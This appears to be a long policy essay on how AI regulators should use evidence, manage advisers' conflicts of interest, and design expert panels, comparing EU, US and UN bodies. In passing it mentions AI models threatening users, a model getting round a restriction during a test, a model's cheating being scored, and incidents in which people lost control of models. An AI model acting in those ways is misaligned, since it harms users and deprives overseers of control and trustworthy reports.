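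Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* accuses Stevenson of relying almost entirely on the 2006 survey. That is unfair, because most of the follow-up trials in the table came later. The essay also cites newsletters that list dozens of newer successes, but a list of successes can't show how often programmes succeed. Its best point is that trials helped to end Scared Straight, a programme that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them out of crime but increased offending. Research that stops harmful measures is worth paying for, even if it seldom finds good ones.

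Stevenson seems right that a new programme with indirect aims will probably achieve little, and her critics seem right that this is a reason for more testing. Vital City's *Causal Research* recommends running faster trials in more settings and trying to find out why a result didn't repeat. A regulator shown an impressive result should therefore ask whether anyone has repeated it somewhere else, without the people who invented the programme.

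### How far this carries over to AI rules

The 24% figure is a poor estimate of the odds that an AI rule will work, because most of the trials tested attempts to change the lives of individuals, often poor teenagers or former prisoners, whereas AI rules mostly bind companies. The first effect of such a rule can be almost automatic. If the law requires developers to report incidents and fines those who don't, regulators will receive reports. It is uncertain whether the reports will then make developers more careful, and whether the extra care will prevent injuries. If an adviser thinks three steps like these are independent and each has a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all three is only 34%.

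Glied's explanation for the failures suggests that AI rules could do better than crime programmes, because the problems are new and governments may not have made all the easy improvements yet. But a company with good lawyers can adapt to a rule much faster than a teenager can adapt to a boot camp. A developer might split a training run to stay under a compute threshold, or fill its safety framework with vague promises.

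How much to expect from academic advice therefore depends on how much of it is a prediction about people.

| What the regulator asks | Predictions about people that the answer needs | What academics can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this test measure what it claims to? | Hardly any | An answer that other specialists can check |
| Should developers be liable for harm? | Whether companies take more care, and whether victims sue and can prove the cause | Ways the rule could fail, and experience from older industries |
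| Should developers need a licence? | Whether they comply, move abroad or give up, and whether licensed companies use the scheme against rivals | Evidence from other licensed industries |
| Should the state retrain workers who lose jobs to AI? | Which jobs disappear, who enrols, and whom employers hire | Trials of earlier job programmes |

It is hard to tell whether METR's time horizon measures a model's ability to finish long tasks, but researchers can study this by running models and examining the failures, without having to guess how companies will react to a law.

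Labour measures have the most direct evidence, and it isn't encouraging. Stevenson reports that an eight-site trial of programmes for people who struggle to find work found lasting effects on employment from only one. Job Corps, a national scheme for disadvantaged young Americans, raised earnings for several years before the gains faded. An accountant displaced by AI may respond differently because she has more education and a work history, so these trials can't show that retraining her would fail. They are a reason to test a retraining scheme before promising that it will solve the problem.

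### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a regulator who responds to such weak predictions of a rule's effects by waiting for better evidence can make the evidence worse. Evidence depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after users found that its Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so a regulator who acts only on existing findings will neglect harms that are hard to study or haven't happened yet.

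Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a harm without precedent. It flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because if every flight carries the same independent risk, they are compatible at the 95% confidence level with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

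They list 15 measures of this kind, including government AI institutes, registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the United Kingdom and the United States had one each, a government AI institute. California has since added several through SB 53.

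Casper and colleagues are too relaxed about the costs. They call the extra paperwork from a registration threshold practically negligible, which is plausible for a short form. An independent risk assessment is much more expensive, and it starts to resemble a substantive rule if a developer can't release its model until the assessor has finished. They also expect documentation to make companies more careful, since courts and the public could read it. That prediction is as uncertain as the ones in the table, and companies may respond by writing less frankly. But reporting duties are justified even if no company becomes more careful, because the regulator learns which models exist and what has gone wrong with them.

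Casper and colleagues criticized, among other work, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues thought that others could use the article to justify delay, and that its proposed milestones, such as a classification of risks, were too vague to act on.

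The same 17 researchers and three others then argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, that policy should also help to generate evidence. The researchers say policymakers can respond to expert disagreement about a risk by looking for ways to get evidence sooner. According to Beckwith's (2025) summary of the article, *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, they also note that what people accept as credible evidence differs between areas of AI policy.

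The two groups now agree on that point. Both want governments to produce new evidence as well as use what they have, and neither thinks expert disagreement alone justifies doing nothing. Both also accept that a restrictive rule needs more support than a reporting requirement. They may still differ over how much more, since that depends on how they weigh a missed danger against a false alarm.

### Rules that regulators can correct

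A regulator that can't predict a rule's effects well should prefer a rule it can undo. In the earlier example, a miss was 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the duties were worth imposing only if the probability of danger exceeded 16.7%. If a review after two years let the regulator drop needless duties, and this cut the harm from a false alarm from 1 unit to 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 5), or about 5.7%. At a 10% probability of danger, temporary duties would then be worth imposing, although permanent ones wouldn't. This assumes that the danger, if real, would become apparent within the two years, and that officials would actually drop the duties if it didn't.

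Reporting duties are fairly easy to withdraw, but a licensing scheme is usually harder to abolish because licence holders benefit from keeping others out. Some private decisions can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator may have to act before publication, on weaker evidence than it would accept for other rules.

Review dates work best when lawmakers write down in advance which findings would lead them to tighten, relax or end the rule. A clause that ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it is stronger than one that only requires a report, though companies may delay complying if they expect the rule to lapse. If the mandatory arrest laws had set a date for reviewing the six follow-up trials, legislators would have had to look at the evidence again. A decision not to regulate should have a review date too.

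Reporting duties should start before the main rule takes effect, so that later figures can be compared with earlier ones. Where a rule covers thousands of organisations, such as employers that use AI to choose job applicants, the regulator can also pick at random which to inspect first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share with serious faults from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 employers in each group. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 in each. There are far too few developers of the most advanced models for this, so regulators will have to learn from detailed investigations of single incidents, as air-crash investigators do.

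Officials should also ask academics how liability could fail to make AI companies safer, and where it has failed in other industries. Nobody can forecast well whether it will succeed. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, described one way it can fail in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $0.5 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the harm. A regulator can act on this without a forecast, by requiring insurance and asking what happened in industries where it is already required.

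Past cases need the same care as the trials. An adviser who recommends copying a rule from aviation or medicine should be able to explain why it worked there, whether AI companies are in the same position, and where the same rule failed. The adviser should also say what signs in the first year would show the regulator that the rule wasn't working. For a liability rule, one sign would be insurers charging careful and careless developers the same premium.

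## How to use people from AI companies and manage conflicts of interest

The people who best know how a developer could get round a rule often work for that developer. A regulator who refuses to talk to them loses information that nobody else has, but one who depends on them may end up with rules that suit their employer.

### What company staff know

A company's engineers know how it trains its models, what it changed after a bad test result, and what its logs record. They see a new model months before the public does, and if the company never releases it, outsiders may not learn that it exists. They also know about near misses that may leave no trace outside the company, such as a model getting round a restriction during a test without doing damage. Even METR relied on OpenAI for reports of such incidents.

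The power to demand documents only partly makes up for a lack of inside knowledge. An official has to suspect that a record exists before she can ask for it, and an engineer from an AI company can tell her which records the company keeps. Engineers can also spot requirements that nobody could meet, such as separating the computation of two tasks that shared a chip.

Company staff who advise a regulator usually also promote what their employer wants. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from a former congressional staffer. A cryptocurrency exchange hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime and sent them to a hearing. They gave Congress helpful information from their experience, along with points that served the company.

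### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Wei and colleagues use the term only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so it doesn't apply when a company persuades a regulator to correct an unworkable clause. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

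*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It also warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture. This risk is a good reason to choose advisers carefully, but a weaker reason to do without rules, since some companies would like that outcome best.

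Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. The experts most often named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence (15 interviews), followed by advocacy such as private meetings and dinners (13), influence over academics (10), control of information (9), and the status of technical experts and executives (7). Influence over the media also came up in seven interviews, and donations and gifts in four.

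These counts show what the experts worried about, not how much influence each channel has. The interviewer showed them a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this probably raised the counts. The researchers contacted nobody who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so no company insider could dispute the experts' account. Most interviewees also didn't think companies had already captured US policy.

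Companies can control information by withholding it, releasing it selectively or supplying too much of it. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also turn a political argument into a technical one, where they have better data than anyone else. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel argues that a regulator with few staff is more exposed to all of this because it can't check what companies tell it.

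Cultural closeness is harder to detect. Officials may come to see company staff as colleagues, defer to a famous founder, or like the people they meet most often. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, so ethics rules don't catch it, and many of the interviewees thought targeted remedies would not work.

The evidence on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and companies, is mixed. Von Knebel cites research in which companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. He also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. Both findings could be true if toughness makes an official valuable to employers and a particular job offer then makes her softer. A regulator could therefore require its advisers to report talks about a job as soon as they begin and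 to stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer. This is less burdensome than a long ban on industry jobs, which may put good people off public work.

Research funding can bias the advice regulators get without changing anyone's mind. A company can give money or computing power to academics who already sincerely agree with it, which helps them publish more and get more invitations to advise. Checking whether researchers changed their views after a grant would miss this effect.

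An official who watches only for large companies seeking strict licences to keep out rivals, which is how people often imagine capture, could overlook a quiet request for an exemption. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, likewise finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition.

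### How financial ties affected votes on drugs

The best measurements of how financial ties affect advice come from the committees that advise the FDA on drugs. Their members vote on specific questions, and the FDA records their financial interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties.

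Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a vote for the sponsor are the probability of that vote divided by the probability of any other vote. If members without ties support the sponsor half the time, their odds are 1. A group with an odds ratio of 1.49 then has odds of 1.49, or a probability of about 60% (1.49/2.49). The last column below uses the same 50% baseline, and the intervals are approximations calculated from the published p-values.

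| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 50% (assumed) |
| Any tie, to the sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 60% |
| Ties to both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% |

Owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it, with no ties to its competitors, also went with more votes in its favour, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*

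Surprisingly, members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members with several ties might depend less on any one company, or might be more expert or more sceptical to begin with. But the interval in the third row includes 1.49, so we can't conclude from her figures that several ties are safer than one. She also worried that an adviser with something to hide could collect extra ties to look impartial.

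The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may invite people who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards. It also doesn't show which votes were mistaken or how a member's remarks affected the rest of the committee.

In a later paper, Joseph Golec and James Cooper found little sign that conflicts changed committees' decisions. Committees with a conflict in the drug's favour recommended approval 80% of the time, compared with 69% for committees without conflicts (Gaffney 2015, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*). But the FDA later approved 90% of the drugs in the first group and 71% in the second, so the drugs in the first group may have been better. Golec and Cooper also found that committees with conflicts seldom surprised investors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors who knew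 about a conflict could have allowed for it in their predictions. Gaffney notes that Golec and Cooper didn't check whether the FDA and the committees agreed on each drug, or which drugs regulators later recalled.

Advisers with financial conflicts can change the result of a vote. The FDA allowed some to take part in a review of three cancer immunotherapies. They voted to keep the approved uses more than three-quarters of the time, while the other advisers did so two-thirds of the time. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that one of the six outcomes would have been different without the advisers who had conflicts. Six decisions are too few to show how often this happens.

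The comparison with AI is closest when a panel judges one company's model. When a panel advises on a general rule, every AI company has an interest in the outcome, and an adviser tied to a large developer might favour either a weaker rule or one that its smaller rivals can't afford. Officials then have to ask how the rule would affect that developer.

### Testing other interests in the same way

People who aren't paid by AI companies can have conflicts too. Foundations fund many of the fellowships and institutes that supply AI advisers. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the programme would shift attention from present harms, such as biased software, to catastrophic risks, and pointed to the foundation's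 links with leading AI companies. Supporters can reply that Congress badly needs technical staff and often has no money for them, and that a foundation doesn't profit from a rule the way a company does.

Both arguments have some force, because a fellow may advise honestly and still come from a group whose members mostly share one view of AI. A regulator should ask who selected the fellow, who supervises the work, and whether the fellow's next job depends on the same funder. The question of funding also applies to research on regulatory capture. Gifts from supporters of RAND, a research organisation, paid for the study by Wei and colleagues, and the paper doesn't name the donors.

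Advocacy groups often depend on money from the industries they deal with. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA drug meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11%, the group took money from the drug's sponsor, and the representatives often hadn't disclosed their links with such groups at the meeting. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors in any year for which they couldn't find a list. They didn't test whether the money affected votes, and a patients' group may have wanted new treatments before any company gave it money.

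Someone can also be committed to a conclusion without being paid. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on FDA committees, calls this intellectual bias and treats it separately from financial conflict. This bias may matter as much as financial conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working paper on the same drug committees, found stronger evidence that expertise and links to advocacy groups affected members' votes than that financial interests did. People who campaign for a ban on advanced AI or against all AI rules should have to list their public positions. They can still serve as advisers, since people who have argued for a position may still be able to change their minds.

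Professions have conflicts of interest too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, doctors' employers, universities and media companies among the groups that AI could threaten economically. A medical association that wants a doctor to check every AI diagnosis may be right about safety, but it is also protecting its members' work. An official can ask the association for error rates with and without the doctor's check.

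Many academics who study large models need a company's money, computing power or access to its models. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled asking a small circle of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. Academics rightly say that without such access they would know less about the models they advise on. A laboratory that would have to close if one company withdrew its computing credits is more worrying than one that received a one-off grant for a finished project.

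Former employees have inside knowledge without a current salary to protect. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses at the company would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known this. He also thought it plausible that a company would, in as little as three years, build AI as capable as people at most valuable work. His experience at OpenAI supports that forecast much less well than it supports his account of the company's security.

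A company can respond to a former employee's criticism by saying that the person is bitter, saw only one team's work or now works for a campaign group. Any of these may be true without making a specific claim false. The regulator should ask what the person saw directly and when, and let the company reply in writing. It should also ask whether the person still owns shares in the company, as many former employees do, and whether any agreement restricts what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. A former employee who praises an old employer may be under such an agreement.

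### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude people with ties | Protects the panel's credibility | Removes expertise |
| Require disclosure | Lets officials and the public discount advice | Leaves the bias in place |
| Recuse members from particular decisions | Keeps their expertise for everything else | Breaks down when a rule affects every company |
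| Balance ties across the group | Allows a wide choice of experts | Leaves some bias if most ties point the same way |
| Hear companies as witnesses only | Gets their information without giving them a vote | Depends on the panel asking good questions |
| Place evaluators inside companies | Reaches facts that no witness volunteers | Lets evaluators grow close to their hosts |

In an Oxford submission, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose that nobody with current ties to industry or government sit on the committee that drafts the panel's main report. They would exclude employees of either and anyone who earns significant consulting fees from them, but not former employees. They argue that this strict bar would protect the panel's scientific credibility. There is also a practical reason for it, since readers of a finished report can't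 tell which sentences a company's consultant softened.

Their plan is less strict in its other parts. An industry council would comment on drafts at least three times a year and could add footnotes if its members were unanimous. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. Morse and colleagues think companies may share more if the meetings are regular.

Excluding all advisers with conflicts of interest can deprive a regulator of expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded such advisers from FDA committees, members' average expertise dropped sharply. Votes for approval also rose, which lawmakers hadn't intended. Other changes over the same period may have contributed. But an AI regulator that excluded everyone with industry ties would probably lose even more expertise, since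 so many of the people who have worked on the most capable models have worked with the companies that build them.

Zenner takes the other side for the EU's Scientific Panel. He says the best AI researchers often have research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for companies, and that this needn't be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. (The panel's own independence rule belongs with its selection, in the next section.)

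How well a group dilutes bias depends on the kind of tie its members have to the company. Suppose 11 members vote independently on an evenly balanced question, each with a 50% chance of supporting the company. The company wins half the time. If three members instead have the 60% chance in the table of FDA votes, it wins about 57% of the time. If those three have the advisory-board members' 83% chance, it wins about 74% of the time, and even one such member raises its chance to 58%. Zenner's approach is therefore reasonable for modest grants but not for advisory-board seats or large shareholdings. Adding a member with the opposite bias might even out the votes but may not improve the advice.

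A group's membership also affects what it writes. The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, four of them ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel reports that the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens from its guidelines.

Disclosure is necessary for every other remedy but does little alone. The FDA's form shows how disclosure can fail. Links with advocacy groups belong in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention organisations, according to Kanter and Mankowitz. An AI regulator should ask explicitly about shares, grants, computing credits, unpaid board seats, job negotiations and agreements that restrict speech. It should also decide beforehand which answers would lead to recusal.

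Recusal suits agencies that judge one product at a time. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the FDA's review led to 15 recusals across the 17 most recent meetings of its committees that discuss opioids. About 29 members were invited to each meeting, so about 3% of invitations ended in recusal. On an AI panel, a member with a grant from one developer could sit out the discussion of that developer's model. But an employee of an AI company who had to sit out every rule affecting the company would have almost nothing left to do.

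Current company staff are usually better used as witnesses than as panel members. A panel can question an engineer about how training works, ask a rival's engineer or a former employee the same questions, and then deliberate without any of them. It should publish the evidence unless there is a real security reason not to. Witnesses also need rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. In one analysis of nine years of FDA committee meetings, speakers who disclosed a conflict gave 43% of the 1,481 public testimonies. PharmaVoice notes that the FDA only encourages speakers to disclose.

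A witness can still leave out an incident that nobody asks about. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff, could discover such an incident themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). As of early October 2026, both commitments are voluntary, unlike the external audits that some laws require, so the companies could withdraw them.

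The value of these commitments depends on their terms, which a regulator should ask to see. Evaluators may be little more independent than ordinary contractors if the company chooses and pays them, or can block their conclusions, as OpenAI could have done with some of METR's. Evaluators should be able to see models before release, read incident reports without asking for each one, and take a serious concern straight to the regulator.

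Embedding evaluators in AI companies also brings back the problem of cultural closeness. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University found that bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, some of them stationed inside the banks, deferred too much to the banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants but limits how long each may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate between companies in the same way, though with each move they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that made them useful.

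## How to put together an expert panel: the European Union, the United States and the United Nations compared

Conflict-of-interest rules exclude some candidates, but the regulator still has to decide how many of the others to appoint, which fields and countries they should come from, and what powers they will have. In 2026 the EU and the UN each appointed a panel of experts on AI, while the United States put a small group of officials in charge of coordinating its AI policy.

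### Who sits on the EU's Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 members, the maximum under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members serve renewable two-year terms as individuals, so they can't send a colleague in their place.

Candidates for the European Union's scientific panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). These were evaluating models, assessing risks, reducing risks by technical means, misuse (including weapons and harm to fundamental rights), cyberattacks, protecting models from theft, dangers from a model's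 own behaviour, and measuring compute. Law wasn't a separate area, though a lawyer could qualify through one of the eight.

The Commission reserved seats for countries, but not for any of the eight areas. Each EU member state gets between one and three seats. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), also get between one and three each. At least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 people, must come from these 30 countries. The Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies or if including it would leave an important field uncovered.

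Under the independence rule, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence". Some such qualification is necessary because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with an AI provider, but it means the Commission has to decide which contracts matter. The rule also covers only the expert's own contracts. It doesn't clearly exclude an evaluator whose employer tests models for a company, although candidates are asked on the declaration form whether their research institution has received outside support.

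Panel members may have worked for AI companies in the past. Miles Brundage, for example, is on the panel and worked at OpenAI until 2024. Candidates must declare jobs, consultancies, advisory-board seats and research funding from the past five years, as well as relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission publishes the members' declarations, so outsiders can check whether a member should have stayed out of a particular task.

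### Counting the members

The European Commission gives one nationality for each member. By that count, 47 members come from the EU, with at least one from each of the 27 states. Iceland and Norway have one each, which brings the total from the EU and EEA to 49, one more than the minimum. Of the other 11, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Seven countries have the maximum of three members, so the limits probably affected who was selected.

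A list sorted by nationality can hide how closely some members are connected. Five of the panel's members belong or have belonged to the same research centre, according to the University of Cambridge. They include the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and are listed as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. Three more, from Egypt, Ukraine and China, appear in an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). People who have worked together are more likely to have read the same papers and to trust the same methods, though they may still disagree.

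Most members work in academia, and at least three hold university posts in law: Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven (Oxford Martin School, *Dr Maarten Herbosch*); Michèle Finck, whose appointment the University of Tübingen announced in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026); and Céline Castets-Renard of the University of Ottawa. Other members include an economist, Jakub Growiec, and two biosecurity specialists, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. A few lawyers may well be enough, because the Commission has its own legal service and wants the panel mainly to help evaluate and classify models.

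Castets-Renard was also a vice-chair of a group that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the University of Ottawa's *A new era of AI governance*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, is also on the panel and chaired another drafting group. People who wrote the code know what each commitment was for. But the code's success or failure also affects their reputations, so the AI Office should ask other members to judge whether the code is working.

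### How the panel raises an alarm

The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk.

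An alert goes through five steps:

1. Members start work on it, without needing a request from the AI Office. If at least three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with outside stakeholders.
2. A majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60, must vote for the alert.
3. The panel sends it through a secure channel, with its reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that arrives.
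5. The office either closes the alert or uses its enforcement powers, after informing the European AI Board. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the provider to act, and the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk.

Members who don't vote make an alert harder to pass. If only 40 of the 60 take part, the 31 votes needed are more than three-quarters of those cast. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover a "silence procedure", in which anyone who doesn't object by a deadline normally counts as agreeing. If the panel used that for alerts, inactive members would make an alert easier to pass. A regulator that copies this design should decide before the first emergency whether alerts can pass this way.

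The EU panel can't easily get information from a company. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Only a rapporteur can ask for company documents, and at least a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office can still refuse, but it must give reasons and report its decisions to the Board.

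If the office agrees, the Commission requests the documents from the company, and only the rapporteur and contributors may read them. The other 57 members could then have to vote on an alert without having seen the main evidence for it. The restriction protects trade secrets, since a leak would be more likely with 60 readers. But members who don't want to accuse a company on the word of three colleagues will vote no. A better rule would let any member read the documents in a secure room before voting.

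The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether people can monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help build better AI systems. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, doesn't mention any qualified alert. There may still have been one, because the panel's published opinions can leave out confidential business information.

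### The Advisory Forum

The EU put stakeholders on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. The European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications by companies, civil society groups and academics. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity also have permanent seats, as do three bodies that write technical standards. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them. It covers a wider range of subjects than the Scientific Panel, but it can't issue qualified alerts.

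Separating the Scientific Panel of experts from the forum of stakeholders lets companies explain their practical problems without voting on whether one of their models is dangerous. The separation is incomplete, because Finck sits on the panel while an institute for AI and law at her university has a seat on the forum. This doesn't justify removing either, but the AI Office shouldn't count their agreement as two independent opinions.

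The law requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL complains that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. ECNL promotes the interests of non-profits, so it has a stake in who sits on the forum. Its figure doesn't show that the Commission broke the rule, because universities can also count as non-commercial. Checking the balance would require classifying all 174 members, including academics who receive company funding for their research.

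The forum's size will also limit what it can do in a full meeting. If every member spoke for two minutes, one round would take almost six hours. The forum must meet at least twice a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, so its subgroups will have to do most of the useful work. The people who chair those subgroups and draft their opinions may matter more than the balance of the full membership.

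### The US Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff and have 120 days to produce a report, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

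Clayton has defended the group by saying that its members have diverse skills, and their careers do differ. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But all four trained as lawyers, and none is an AI researcher. They could probably judge whether an agency has the legal power to act on a dangerous model, but none of them has the experience to judge whether METR scored a model's cheating sensibly.

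That would be a serious failing in an expert panel, but the force's job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and some of its members run agencies that will have to carry out the policy. It is closer to a regulator than to an adviser, and officials don't have to be scientists if they have good scientists to ask.

So it matters more whom the force consults. Trump said it would contact consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list doesn't include independent AI researchers, although some may work for the public interest groups. If the force hears about the technology only from companies, it can't check what they tell it. Four officials with 120 days can't run a recruitment like the EU's, which took 350 days from opening applications to appointing the experts. They could still borrow evaluators from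 other agencies, or ask a few outside specialists to review the companies' evidence.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Over 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

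The UN's panel has 40 members, too few to include someone from each of the 193 member countries. Its founding resolution instead aims for regional balance and for no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution. The EU has no limit on members from the same institution and would do well to adopt the UN's. The UN is less strict about conflicts of interest, which members only have to disclose. It didn't adopt the strict bar on industry ties that Morse and colleagues had proposed.

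The panel's job is to review existing research on the risks, benefits and effects of non-military AI and to publish an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can report how well compute predicts ability, for example, but it can't tell governments to adopt a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. It has no power to demand documents from a company or start an investigation.

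This restriction makes sense for a body that answers to governments with very different aims, many of which would reject a report that told them what to do. It should also keep members from presenting a preferred policy as science. But regulators still need advisers to apply the findings to a particular law. The panel is also not neutral on every point, because the authors decide which risks to put in the summary and how much evidence a claim needs to be included.

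| Body | Members | Term | Rule on company ties | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts | 2 years, renewable | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Advise on models and issue alerts |
| EU Advisory Forum | 174 stakeholders and 5 permanent members | 2 years, renewable once for the 174 | Companies can be members | Give opinions on request |
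| US Super Intelligence Force | 4 officials | No fixed term | Federal ethics rules | Coordinate government policy |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | 3 years | Disclosure | Review research without prescribing policy |

### Choosing the size and the members

Zenner thought national quotas would bring in people without current knowledge of advanced models. The published list doesn't show whether he was right. Giving each country one seat took up 29 of the 60, but the Commission could fill the other 31 more freely, within limits of three people per country and 12 outsiders in total.

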